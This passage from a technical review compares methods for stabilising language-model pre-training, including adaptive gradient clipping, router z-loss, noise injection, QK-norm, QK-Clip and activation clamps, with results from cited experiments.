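Developers of rival methods also have an interest in the outcome, but they have no reason to favour the older methods they test. When Wang and colleagues tested SPAM on Llama-2 7B, it scored 48.85%, against 49.69% for global clipping. They used SPAM's default settings and did not tune it for their models. On Qwen3-1.7B, ZClip reduced spikes from 54 to 8, but its average score was the same as global clipping's, 48.42%. It scored 0.6 points higher than global clipping when the prompts included two worked examples.

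In the broadest comparison, Li and colleagues (October 2026) trained a sparse model with 19 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, once with CAST and once with each of nine other methods. They counted a relative spike whenever the gradient norm before clipping was more than twice its median over the previous 100 steps. The table adds the fixed-threshold version of CAST and leaves out three of the nine other methods.

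| Method | Validation loss | Relative spikes |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | 1.8738 | 1 |
| AGC (limits gradients relative to weight size) | 1.8856 | 52 |
| SSC (spectral clipping at a fixed 0.1, without CAST's rescaling) | 1.8864 | 22 |
| AdaGC | 1.8872 | 6 |
| ZClip | 1.8937 | 75 |
| Global clipping at 1 | 1.8962 | 38 |
| Value clipping at 0.1 | 1.9022 | 58 |
| CAST with a fixed threshold | 1.9215 | 6 |

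This result from another team supports AdaGC, which gained 0.009 over global clipping. ZClip's gain of 0.0025 is too small to interpret from single runs. AGC came second here but did worse than global clipping on Llama-2 7B in tests by Wang and colleagues, so rankings do not carry over reliably between models.

CAST's lead over global clipping is 0.022, which is larger than the usual variation between seeds. But all the runs shared one learning rate and ended before any decay, which might have changed the ranking. CAST's steps also took about 2% longer than those of the closest spectral method.

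CAST applies spectral clipping, its singular-value rule, only to certain matrices. For the expert layers and embeddings, which contain more than 95% of the parameters, it limits each tensor's norm to 1.3 times a running average. Li and colleagues did not test the norm limit without spectral clipping, so the limit could account for part of the gain.

Spike counts did not predict quality well. AGC had 52 relative spikes and AdaGC had 6, but AGC's validation loss was slightly lower. The fixed-threshold version of CAST also had 6, and its loss was the highest of all the runs. These counts measure spikes in the gradients before clipping, not failures in the loss.

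The tests of all four adaptive methods share a weakness in their baseline. Each team set the global clipping threshold to 1 and did not report trying a lower value. In the run by Li and colleagues, the median gradient norm under global clipping was 0.154, and only 10 of 4,500 steps had a norm above 1, so the baseline was almost unclipped. A fixed threshold of 0.3, about twice the median norm, might have clipped many of the same spikes as the adaptive rule. The result of Crawshaw and colleagues suggests that such a threshold might do little harm to model quality under Adam. Without a comparison against a well-tuned fixed threshold, it is hard to know how much of the adaptive methods' gain comes from adapting and how much from clipping more tightly.

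### Letting SGD take larger steps

Clipping made a much greater difference to SGD. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (May 2026) attributes much of SGD's poor performance to its need for low learning rates. Higher rates are unsafe because gradients spike suddenly in individual layers, and because frequent tokens receive far larger gradients than rare ones in the output layer. Unlike SGD, Adam evens out these differences.

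The study trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with two limits, one on each layer's update and one on each vocabulary token's row of output-layer weights. The limits raised the best learning rate from 0.25 to 300 and lowered validation loss from 3.48 to 2.26, which closed about 96% of the gap with Adam's 2.21.

Benchmark accuracy followed the same pattern, averaging 31.9% over eight tasks for plain SGD, 55.2% for SGD with the two limits and 57.6% for Adam. The result also seems repeatable at small scale, since four seeds of the 130-million-parameter model gave losses between 3.24 and 3.26 with clipping. When the same model trained on 20 times as many tokens, its loss gap to Adam shrank from 0.13 to 0.04.

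In this experiment, clipping improved the model because it allowed larger steps where gradients were not clipped. SGD with clipping and SGD without it each had their own tuned learning rate, so the gain does not come from using a rate that suited only one. Adam was still better than clipped SGD at every model size in the study, so a developer already using Adam would gain nothing by switching.

### The share of clipped steps

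Engineers often monitor how many steps a run clips, and Google considers clipping more than half of them a warning sign. In these experiments, that share poorly predicted how much clipping reduced model quality. Crawshaw and colleagues clipped every step with almost no reduction in quality. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the global threshold rarely clipped but gave a worse model than several stricter rules.

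Kumar and colleagues varied ZClip's threshold. The training loss was 2.182 at a threshold of 1.5, 2.180 at 2.5 and 2.201 at 4. Lower thresholds clipped more often with no visible harm in this range, but clipping too rarely left one spike.

The versions of CAST more clearly separate how often clipping happens from how severe it is. Late in training, the full method reshaped 88% of the matrices under its spectral rule and a version without row and column scaling reshaped 40%, but their validation losses were almost the same (1.8738 and 1.8747). The versions with a fixed threshold and a gradually falling threshold had losses of 1.9215 and 1.9034. Both reshaped every matrix, so the share of matrices reshaped can't explain the difference between them.

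In the SGD study, a small amount of clipping had a very large effect. For 98% of training, clipping affected fewer than 100 of the output layer's 32,000 rows, and most of the time it affected no other layer. After the unstable early phase, clipping barely changed the direction of the updates.

The change in direction that clipping causes is worth measuring alongside the share of gradients clipped. Global clipping doesn't change the direction of a single batch's gradient, so under Adam the variation in gradient norms from batch to batch matters more than the number that exceed the threshold.

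## Experiments on added noise and on sparse models

*ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest side-by-side measurements of stability and quality, comparing six ways of stabilising a sparse model. Every run with a fix was stable, but five of the six fixes raised the average loss. The exception was the router z-loss, a small penalty on the scores that decide where each token goes. Two of the other five added noise, and later work gives little reason to use noise in pre-training.

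### Routers and rounding

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, replaces some of these networks with a set of alternatives, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. The router gives each expert a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the logits x₁ to x_N into probabilities:

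pᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

The token goes only to the few experts with the highest probabilities, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

The exponentials make a router sensitive to rounding. An error of 0.5 in a logit changes its exponential by a factor of about 1.6, whatever the logit's size, and rounding errors tend to be larger for larger logits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.016 apart between 2 and 4, 0.25 apart between 32 and 64, and 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Zoph and colleagues give the example of ten logits of 128 and one of 128.5. Rounding to bfloat16 turns 128.5 into 128, so the top expert's probability falls from 14.2% to 9.1%, the same as the others. Errors like this change how much weight an expert's output gets and can determine whether a token reaches a second expert.

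### Six fixes for one model

Zoph and colleagues tested a model with 32 experts in every fourth feed-forward layer. It used about as much computation as T5-XL, an older model with 3 billion parameters. They chose this size because smaller models rarely failed and larger ones cost too much to train repeatedly. They trained the model for 20,000 steps to fill in missing stretches of text, and used text in many languages because that made failures more common. They ran the baseline with six random seeds and each fix with three.

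Two of the fixes removed parts of the network that multiply learned quantities together: gated units, which multiply two transformations of the same input, and scale parameters, which are learned multipliers applied after normalisation. Two more fixes added noise. Input jitter multiplies the router's inputs by random factors between 0.99 and 1.01, and dropout sets a random tenth of the network's internal values to zero at each step. The last two were a tight limit on each weight update and the router z-loss. The paper reports quality as negative loss, so the signs here are reversed.

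| Change to the model | Stable runs | Loss on English text (± standard deviation) | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 1.755 ± 0.02 | |
| Router z-loss | 3 of 3 | 1.741 ± 0.02 | −0.014 |
| Input jitter | 3 of 3 | 1.777 ± 0.03 | 0.022 |
| Dropout | 3 of 3 | 1.822 ± 0.11 | 0.067 |
| No gated units | 3 of 3 | 1.849 ± 0.02 | 0.094 |
| No scale parameters | 3 of 3 | 2.020 ± 0.06 | 0.265 |
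| Update clipping at 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 4.206 ± 0.17 | 2.451 |

Three stable runs out of three are weak evidence that any single fix works. If a third of runs fail without a fix, one that does nothing will produce the same result about 30% of the time. Eighteen stable runs out of eighteen would be very unlikely if none of the fixes worked, but it is impossible to tell from the counts alone which ones did.

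The losses are more informative, though only for the larger differences. Removing the gated units or the scale parameters raised the loss by more than six standard errors, and update clipping clearly raised it too. The z-loss, input jitter and dropout each changed it by only about one standard error. Zoph and colleagues conclude that noise significantly reduced quality, but three seeds are too few to establish that, or to rule out that the z-loss raises the loss by 0.01 or so. The z-loss also had an advantage because they tuned its strength for the best quality in a sweep. They do not report retuning the learning rate for any of the fixes.

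Zoph and colleagues name tight gradient clipping as a fix that harms quality too much, but their experiment limited the update instead. It used Adafactor, which, like Adam, divides gradients by a running estimate of their size, and it applied the limit after that division. The division offsets tight gradient clipping but not a limit applied afterwards, so a tight update limit shortens the steps just as a much lower learning rate would. The severe quality loss from update clipping is therefore compatible with the finding of Crawshaw and colleagues that clipping every gradient did almost no harm under Adam. Looser update limits did not reliably stabilise the model.

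The gated units and scale parameters improved the model's quality but made it less stable, so removing them reduced quality. With the router z-loss in place, Zoph and colleagues added another learned multiplier to the experts of a different model. They saw no instability, and the change lowered the model's loss from 1.369 to 1.361.

### How the router penalty works

For a batch of B tokens and N experts, the router z-loss is

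L_z = (1/B) Σ (log Σⱼ e^(xⱼ))²

where the outer sum runs over tokens and the inner one over experts. Zoph and colleagues multiplied it by 0.001 and added it to the training loss.

The penalty can fall without any change in routing, because adding the same number to all of a token's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged. The softmax depends only on differences between logits. In the example with ten logits of 128 and one of 128.5, the logarithm is about 130.5, so the weighted penalty is 0.001 × 130.5² ≈ 17, nearly ten times the model's ordinary loss. Subtracting 128 from every logit cuts the penalty to 0.006. The logits become 0 and 0.5, which bfloat16 represents exactly, so the top expert gets its correct probability of 14.2%.

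For any set of routing probabilities, some shift brings the penalty to zero, so the router does not have to choose between low logits and good routing. The match is imperfect in practice, since one set of router weights has to produce a suitable shift for every token. But the penalty is also weak when it is not needed. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, derives its gradient for a logit xᵢ, which with a target of zero is

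2c·(log Σⱼ e^(xⱼ))·pᵢ

where c is the penalty's weight. This gradient shrinks to nothing as the logarithm approaches zero. Dropout and tight update clipping, by contrast, interfere with learning at every step, whether or not the router is in trouble.

The penalty encourages the router to produce small logits. A hard cap on the logits would be simpler, but it would act after rounding had already introduced an error, and it would create new errors. With a cap of 50, for example, logits of 60 and 70 would become equal.

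Rounding may not fully explain the instability. Zoph and colleagues already computed the router's probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic, but their largest models still did not train reliably. The penalty reduced this model's quality only slightly, if at all, but they did not test separately whether it worked by reducing rounding errors.

### Router penalties in newer models

ST-MoE is an old design with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output, whereas most current language models have only a decoder. Zoph and colleagues found decoder-only models more stable, so a current model might need the penalty less.

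Few researchers have tested the penalty since. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) note in *Slicing and Dicing* that many projects adopt it and its default weight without discussion. In early experiments for their study of more than 2,000 sparse models, removing the penalty had little effect on quality. Their models used at most 300 million parameters per token, and they expected router instability mainly above a billion, so they kept the penalty as a precaution.

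The most favourable later result comes from *OLMoE* (2024), which trained an open model of about that size, with 7 billion parameters of which each token uses about 1 billion. It compared no penalty with a single penalty weight, 0.001. The penalty reduced spikes, lowered training and validation loss, and improved benchmark results. It also slowed training by about 2%, so a comparison at equal training time would be slightly less favourable.

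The z-loss does not solve every router problem. The model in *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) has 512 experts per layer and sends each token to 26 of them. With the z-loss alone, one layer effectively used only 28 experts, and its busiest expert handled about 20 times an equal share of tokens. Adding a weak penalty on uneven use raised the effective number to 474 and lowered the best training loss from 4.163 to 4.119. A strong penalty on uneven use raised the loss. Every run included the z-loss, so the comparison does not show how the z-loss itself affects model quality.

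*Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing* (2026) draws a similar distinction for routers that select which tokens receive extra computation. Penalties that steered the router toward particular tokens could make the language model worse. The paper describes penalties for numerical stability as often harmless, but it bases this on its reading of earlier work on mixture-of-experts models, not on its own experiments.

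The z-loss may do some harm in fine-tuning. *Router Prior Bias* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Moonlight-16B-A3B, a sparse model, with the z-loss gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning on both data sets tested. The z-loss results came from a separate set of runs, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. A trained router already divides up tokens in a useful way, and the z-loss does nothing to preserve that division.

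Two models that both use a weight of 0.001 can still have penalties of different strengths. Kim shows that the strength depends on how the software averages the penalty over experts. If each token goes to eight experts, one convention makes the penalty eight times weaker than a plain average over tokens and another makes it eight times stronger, a 64-fold difference. When Kim adjusted the weights to compensate, training behaved the same under each convention. Copying the ST-MoE weight without its averaging rule could therefore make the penalty too weak to help or strong enough to interfere with learning.

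### Where noise enters training

**Gradients.** Adding random numbers to the gradient is supposed to help training leave bad regions of the loss surface. On a bowl-shaped loss it only does harm. If the gradient already has noise variance s², extra noise of variance τ² raises the noise floor, the loss that remains however long training continues, by

ητ² / (2(2 − ηλ))

In the steep direction of the earlier example, with a learning rate η of 0.01, a curvature λ of 100 and s² = 4, adding noise with a variance of 4 doubles the remaining loss from 0.02 to 0.04. The stability limit stays at 2/λ, so the added noise does not improve stability in the bowl model. Any improvement would have to come from an effect that the model omits, such as noise moving the parameters towards flatter regions.

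Extra noise also slows learning under Adam, because it raises the running average of squared gradients that Adam uses to scale down each step. Adding noise three times as large as a parameter's steady gradient shrinks its average step to about a third of its original size. Parameters with small gradients are affected most.

**Inputs and embeddings.** Noise can also go into the vectors that represent the input tokens. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on making language models' answers more varied, works out the effect of noise with variance σ² by expanding the loss to second order. The noise averages zero, so its first-order effect cancels, and the expected loss becomes approximately

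L + (σ²/2) × (sum of the curvatures along the disturbed embeddings)

The noise therefore acts as a penalty on curvature. This could help stability, because training in flatter regions remains stable at higher learning rates, although the formula covers only curvature with respect to the embeddings. The penalty could also lead to a worse model. Suppose one solution has a loss of 2.00 and a total curvature of 40, and another has a loss of 2.01 and a curvature of 10. With σ² = 0.001, their expected losses under noise are 2.020 and 2.015, so minimising the expected loss would favour the second solution even though it predicts text less well.

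Dropout removes a random subset of the network's activations at every training step. This discourages the network from memorising its training data, but it also makes the gradient noisier. *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth* (2021) proves that a related method, which skips whole layers at random, has an effect on the gradient that approaches that of adding Gaussian noise in very deep residual networks. The argument about the noise floor should therefore partly carry over.

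Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, measured how dropout affects quality when models see their training data only once, as most large language models do. They trained BERT-base and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at different dropout rates. The models without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Unlike learning-rate warm-up, dropout visibly lowered quality even when used for only the first 35% of training, although earlier work had proposed such early use to steady the start of training.

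Input jitter is meant to stop a router from depending on tiny differences. A 1% change moves a logit of 1 by only 0.01 but a logit of 100 by 1, which may be enough to send the token to a different expert. The noise is therefore strongest when the logits are already too large, and it doesn't shrink them.

Zoph and colleagues also tried adding noise in pre-training to make it more like fine-tuning, where dropout is common. They used dropout, switched off whole experts at random, and rewarded the router for spreading its choices across experts. Each method either damaged pre-training too much or failed to improve fine-tuning.

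Very few recent studies test whether noise stabilises current sparse models. Liu and colleagues measured quality but not stability, and their models were not sparse. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) measured stability, with 20 seeds per setting, but the noise was in the training text. No runs on clean text diverged, while noisy text made some runs diverge, more often when the share of noise was higher or the model was larger. Corrupted text is different from a small random change to a gradient, so this result does not settle whether jitter or dropout can stabilise training, though it does show that noise does not protect training in general.

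### Experiments in which noise helped

The best evidence for gradient noise comes from Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*. They added bell-shaped noise to every entry of the gradient and reduced its variance over time:

variance at step t = a / (1 + t)^0.55

where a was 0.01, 0.3 or 1. Their first test was a 20-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, trained with plain SGD. The results depended heavily on the network's starting weights:

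| Starting weights | Gradient clipping | Best accuracy, no noise | Best accuracy, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 10 | 11.4% | 94.5% |
| Simple random values | None | 89.9% | 96.7% |
| Simple random values | 10 | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| Values designed for deep networks (He et al.) | 10 | 97.4% | 97.2% |

When every weight starts at zero, the hidden layers get no gradient to learn from, and added noise lets them start learning. The benefit disappeared with well-chosen starting weights. Tuned clipping gave comparable accuracy without noise, and noise did not help a five-layer network. Dropout is also a kind of noise, but it limited the best accuracy to 11.3% in the 20-layer network with simple random starting weights, so it could not replace the added noise there.

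Noise also helped some networks that were designed to learn algorithms but often failed to find a solution. In binary multiplication, 58 of 7,290 runs reached an error below 1% with noise, compared with 28 without it. In finding an item in a linked list, noise raised the share of fully successful runs from 1.3% to 11.3%. Neelakantan and colleagues also found that noise lowered training error in a question-answering network, so the benefit did not come only from reduced memorisation.

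A language model in pre-training differs because its designers have already chosen starting weights and normalisation layers that let it learn from the first steps. A stabiliser has to prevent a later failure without raising the final loss. The noise levels do not transfer either. Even with a = 0.01, the noise at step 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.008 per parameter, roughly 250 times the size of each parameter's gradient in the earlier example of a billion parameters sharing a gradient norm of 1. In several of their experiments, Neelakantan and colleagues added the noise after clipping, so clipping would not have reduced it.

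Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, found a much larger benefit from noise in fine-tuning. They disturbed the embeddings of each training example with random values between −1 and 1, multiplied by

α / √(Ld)

where L is the number of tokens, d is the length of each embedding and α sets the strength. They then compared the models' answers with those of an older model, using GPT-4 as the judge. For LLaMA-2 7B fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction set, the share of wins rose from 29.8% to 64.7%. The average over four instruction sets rose from 57.7% to 72.8%, while scores on standard multiple-choice tests stayed about the same.

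Part of this gain may come from length, because the Alpaca model's answers became almost three times as long and judges tend to prefer longer ones. But length does not explain all of it. In a test with the older LLaMA-1, asking the ordinary model for long, comprehensive answers raised its win rate from 32% to 48%, while training with noise raised it to 62%. Jain and colleagues also tried three noise levels and reported the best, which favours the noisy models slightly, but on Alpaca all three levels beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin.

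Jain and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting. They trained for three passes over small instruction sets, and the models trained without noise copied more wording from the training answers. Training with noise clearly raised the loss on the training set, even when that loss was measured without noise, but slightly lowered the loss on a different instruction set. In pre-training, nearly every batch is new text, so there is little memorisation to prevent, and a higher training loss would usually mean a higher validation loss too. Jain and colleagues did not test whether embedding noise prevents spikes or divergence, so their result does not support using it as a stabiliser.

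## Experiments on limiting attention scores and activations

Attention scores, like the router scores of a sparse model, can grow until training fails. In recent experiments, limits on these scores did little harm to model quality at ordinary learning rates, and some improved it. A strict limit on the whole network, however, made quality much worse.

### Why attention scores run away

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by two learned weight matrices, one to produce a query q and the other to produce a key k. The attention logit between tokens i and j is

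zᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d

where d is the number of entries in each query or key. Both matrices enter this product, so doubling both makes every logit four times larger. Doubling an ordinary weight matrix only doubles its output. Wortsman and colleagues suspect that this is why attention logits are the first values in the network to become large. In their runs, the logits grew because the queries and keys became longer, not because they pointed more closely in the same direction.

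Suppose a query gives two tokens scores of 2 and 1. The softmax then puts 73% of the attention on the first token. If the query and key weight matrices both double, the scores quadruple to 8 and 4, and the first token gets 98%. If the matrices double again, the scores are 32 and 16, and the second token gets about one ten-millionth of the attention. Small changes in the scores now make almost no difference to the attention weights, so the layer gets almost no gradient for moving attention back to the second token.

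This collapse onto single tokens may not fully explain the failures. Wortsman and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function applied to each attention logit separately, and the logits still grew and destabilised training.

### Small models at high learning rates

Making large models fail repeatedly in training is too expensive, so Wortsman and colleagues looked for the same failures in small models trained at high learning rates. They trained GPT-2-style models for 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens, using AdamW, 5,000 warm-up steps and global gradient clipping at 1. For each model size, they ran their sweep of seven learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3, with and without QK-norm, which earlier researchers had used to stabilise a 22-billion-parameter image model.

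Without QK-norm, training diverged at high learning rates, and larger models diverged at lower rates than smaller ones. With QK-norm, even a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained without diverging at a learning rate of 0.3. QK-norm also made models much less sensitive to the learning rate, though sensitivity still rose with model size. Adjusting each layer's learning rate to its width kept the best learning rate constant across model sizes, but the models still needed QK-norm at high rates.

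A model that can train at a learning rate of 0.3 may still do better at a lower one. Wortsman and colleagues found that the loss curves with and without QK-norm were indistinguishable below a critical learning rate, above which only the models with QK-norm trained well. In this experiment, QK-norm widened the range of usable rates without visibly reducing quality at lower ones. It improves the best achievable loss only if the best rate lies above the critical value, which is more likely in larger models because the critical value falls with size.

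Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a training failure from the growth of the logits. They recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer at step 2,000 and fitted a curve to its growth with model size at each learning rate. Every run in which this logit exceeded 10,000 had diverged. From the curve for a learning rate of 0.01, they predicted that the logit would exceed 10,000 at the next model size. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model at this rate without QK-norm. It diverged, and its largest logit was close to the prediction. This was only one test, but it was demanding because they made the prediction before training the model.

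High learning rates and large logits occurred together in these runs, so either could have caused the damage. To separate them, Wortsman and colleagues rescaled the queries and keys of a 10-million-parameter model to set the size of its largest logit. The loss began to rise when that logit reached about 1,000. At 10,000, the loss was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers, which predicts each token from the previous one alone. Large logits are therefore harmful in themselves. The usual limits of 30 to 100 are well below the level at which this small model's loss began to rise.

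The study covered slow divergence, not sudden spikes. QK-norm does not reliably prevent spikes: Qwen3-1.7B, which has it, still spiked often under global clipping.

### QK-norm and soft-capping

One common version of QK-norm rescales each query q to

q̂ = g ⊙ q/√(mean of q²)

where g is a set of learned multipliers, one for each entry, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Keys get the same treatment with their own multipliers. If all the multipliers are 1, each normalised vector has length √d and no logit can exceed √d, which is 8 for vectors with 64 entries. The multipliers can grow, so the bound is not absolute, but with 64 entries they would have to reach about 11 in both queries and keys before a logit could reach 1,000.

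With normalisation, doubling the query matrix also no longer changes the logits, and an update of a given size changes the direction of a large matrix less than that of a small one. Weight growth therefore slows learning, whereas without normalisation it would amplify it.

QK-norm acts on every token at every step, even when the logits pose no risk to stability. An ordinary attention layer can make a token attract more attention by giving it a longer key, but QK-norm removes this ability because only the key's direction matters after normalisation.

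Soft-capping leaves queries and keys alone and compresses the logits:

z → c·tanh(z/c)

With a cap c of 50, soft-capping changes a logit of 5 to 4.98, one of 50 to 38 and one of 200 to 49.97. The effect is noticeable only when logits approach the cap. Far above the cap, the curve is nearly flat, so little gradient is left to bring the logit back down. At a logit of 200, only about 0.1% of the gradient passes through.

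Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Methods of improving LLM training stability*, compared these limits in a model with 830 million parameters. They first tested each version at six learning rates, from 0.006 to 0.08, to find where it diverged. They then trained the most stable versions on 200 billion tokens at an ordinary learning rate of 0.0003. Their perplexity measurements have a margin of error of 0.1.

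| Limit | Highest rate that trained | Perplexity at 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 11.19 |
| Soft-capping at 50 | 0.04 | 11.24 |
| QK-norm | 0.04 | 10.84 |
| QK-norm and soft-capping | 0.06 | 11.00 |
| QK-norm, with attention and feed-forward outputs also normalised | 0.04 | 10.87 |
| Normalisation after the query, key and value layer instead of before it | 0.06 | 10.85 |

Soft-capping had no measurable effect on quality, as expected if few logits came near the cap at this rate. QK-norm lowered the loss by about 0.03 even though it acts all the time, so a constant limit doesn't have to make the model worse. Whether the limit blocks something the model needs in order to learn matters more. Dropout and tight update clipping did so in the sparse-model experiments, but fixing the lengths of queries and keys apparently did not.

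The 0.03 improvement may not contradict the indistinguishable curves that Wortsman and colleagues reported, because the two studies used different data and model designs, and a difference of 0.03 would be hard to see on a plot covering three orders of magnitude in learning rate. *PLaMo-100B* (2024), the report on a Japanese language model, also found in preliminary tests that QK-norm did no harm. The full training run was stable, but the developers could not say whether QK-norm was the reason.

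Combining QK-norm with soft-capping allowed a higher learning rate than QK-norm alone but gave slightly worse perplexity at the ordinary rate. The difference of 0.16 barely exceeds the margin of error. The stability ranking is also rough, because Rybakov and colleagues trained each version once at each learning rate, with the same seed, and tested no rates between 0.04 and 0.06.

In the runs that diverged, the outputs of several layers, including the attention and feed-forward blocks, grew to more than twice their normal size. Normalising those outputs as well as the queries and keys did not allow higher learning rates than normalising the queries and keys alone. Runaway attention logits therefore probably caused the growth elsewhere in the network.

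Halving every logit helped much less, allowing a learning rate of only 0.008. Training can undo a fixed reduction like this by increasing the query and key weights by about 41% each.

### Correcting the weights after each step

The report on *Kimi K2*, a trillion-parameter sparse model, introduced QK-Clip, which limits attention logits by shrinking the weights behind them. During each step, the training program records the largest logit S in each attention head, one of the units that attend to the text in parallel. After the optimiser's update, it calculates

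γ = min(1, τ/S)

and multiplies the head's query and key matrices by √γ each. With a threshold τ of 100 and a largest logit of 400, γ is 0.25 and both matrices shrink by half. The same input would then produce a logit of 100.

QK-Clip does nothing unless a logit exceeds the threshold, so it should not affect the quality of a run where none does. When it acts, it shrinks every logit in the head, including the small ones, and only after the large logit has contributed to the gradient.

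QK-Clip has a practical advantage over QK-norm in models with multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed version of the keys. QK-norm would require these models to rebuild the full keys when they generate text, which they otherwise avoid. QK-Clip adds no work after training ends.

*Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) compared QK-Clip with QK-norm in models of about 1 billion parameters trained with Muon. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the methods performed about equally, with QK-norm slightly ahead. All of them did much better at 0.003, but QK-Clip fell behind, especially with latent attention. At 0.03, QK-Clip could not keep training stable at either threshold tested, 30 or 100. QK-norm did best overall, including with latent attention, though it would be impractical to use there.

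They also tested a lower learning rate for the query and key matrices alone. Training was unstable when every matrix had a learning rate of 0.03, but lowering the rate for these two kinds of matrix stabilised it completely. Lowering the rate for the whole model would have unnecessarily slowed learning in hundreds of millions of other parameters.

A fixed reduction still did worse than an adjustable one. Anson and Aitchison's own method, QuacK, ties the learning rate of each query matrix to the size of the matching key matrix:

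query rate = τη × (initial size of key matrix)/(current size of key matrix)

Here η is the learning rate for the rest of the model and τ is a tuned constant, not the QK-Clip threshold. The rate for the key matrix depends on the query matrix in the same way. QuacK scales the rates this way because a change in a query affects the logits in proportion to the length of the keys. If the key matrix triples in size, the query rate falls to a third, so each step still changes the logits by about the same amount. QuacK does not limit the logits directly, but it kept the largest ones under control in these runs.

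With ordinary attention, QuacK had slightly higher loss than QK-norm but trained about 10% faster because it skipped two normalisations per layer. QuacK might therefore come out ahead if the two were compared at equal training time. With latent attention, QuacK did best among the methods suitable for practical use.

Each model in these runs trained on only about 1 billion tokens, around one-twentieth of the compute-optimal amount, and the learning rate never decayed. The results are therefore better evidence of which methods keep training stable at high learning rates early on than of how good a finished model would be.

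### Clamped activations

A similar product appears in the gated units of many feed-forward layers. SwiGLU, a common design, computes

h = SiLU(a) ⊙ b

where a and b are the unit's two linear transformations of its input. SiLU(a) is a/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is almost equal to a when a is large and positive. If the weights behind both a and b double, large entries of h therefore grow about fourfold, just as attention logits do.

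A clamp cuts off extreme values of a and b before the multiplication. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a family of large sparse models, kept b between −10 and 10 and capped a at 10, so no entry of h could exceed 100 in size. It reports that this removed outliers and helped stabilise training "without compromising performance". But it gives no figures for runs with and without the clamp, and it also changed how the routers were updated, so the evidence that clamping doesn't reduce model quality is weak.

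*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a sparse model in which the activations of one or two experts in some of the deeper layers grew rapidly while the other experts behaved normally. Its developers compared clipping the activations, clipping the weights and clipping nothing. The training loss looked the same in all three cases, so clipping did no visible harm. Without clipping, however, activations exploded in the last layers. Weight clipping only delayed the explosion, while activation clipping prevented it. Because the loss did not reveal the problem, the team recommends comparing the largest expert's activations with the median expert's.

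Clamps have a weakness that soft-capping shares in milder form. Once a value passes the threshold, its gradient is exactly zero, so that example can no longer teach the weights to produce a smaller value. In the tests described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a clamped SwiGLU reduced activations but left some outliers. The team tried several alternatives:

| Change | Effect on activations | Effect on quality or speed |
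|---|---|---|
| Clamped SwiGLU | Smaller, but outliers remained | Not reported |
| GLU in place of SwiGLU | Stable | Lower benchmark scores |
| Gated RMSNorm with AttnRes (two changes to the architecture) | Stable | No visible loss of quality, about 5% slower |
| Penalty on the size of expert outputs | Growth limited, later loss spike prevented | No visible loss of quality or speed |

GLU replaces SiLU(a) with a number between 0 and 1, so h can grow only in proportion to b. This keeps the product of two large values from growing out of control, but it also changes what the layer can compute, which may explain the lower scores. The team chose the penalty, a form of z-loss applied to the experts' combined output. Unlike a clamp, a penalty keeps pushing large values down. The developer ran these tests while building its own model, and "no visible loss" does not rule out a small loss.

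### Starting with half the layers

In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent instability with architecture warm-up, which makes the network shallower at the start of training. The method is based on the edge of stability. For Adam with β₁ = 0.9, training becomes unstable when the curvature, after Adam's rescaling, exceeds about 38/η, where η is the learning rate, so the limit is lowest when the learning rate peaks. Deeper networks tend to have higher curvature. At a peak learning rate of 0.008, an 8-layer model trained smoothly, but models with 16 and 32 layers diverged.

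Architecture warm-up begins with half the layers switched off. Their weights are zero, so each one passes its input through unchanged. When learning-rate warm-up ends, the program switches these layers on in four groups, 500 steps apart. Because their weights start at zero, their effect on the curvature grows gradually. The timing mattered little, and switching them all on at once gave similar results.

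Ramasinghe and colleagues compared this with other stabilisers in 16-layer models with 1 billion parameters, trained with AdamW at a peak learning rate of 0.008. The table shows validation perplexity on three text datasets.

| Text | No stabiliser | QK-norm | QK-Clip | Soft-capping | Architecture warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Diverged | 49.88 | Diverged | 51.41 | 25.02 |
| DCLM | 165.62 | 61.57 | Diverged | 43.38 | 22.64 |
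| OLMo-Mix | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged | 18.54 |

QK-Clip did worst, often producing invalid numbers partway through a run. Its developers designed it for Muon, and these runs used AdamW, but Anson and Aitchison also found it unstable with Muon at their highest learning rate. The high learning rate therefore seems to be part of the problem, because it can let weights grow a lot between corrections.

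The learning rate in the table was deliberately extreme, at 20 times the 0.0004 that Ramasinghe and colleagues use as the standard, well-tuned rate for models of this type. The comparison therefore measures which method works best at a rate few developers would choose, not how much each method reduces quality when properly tuned.

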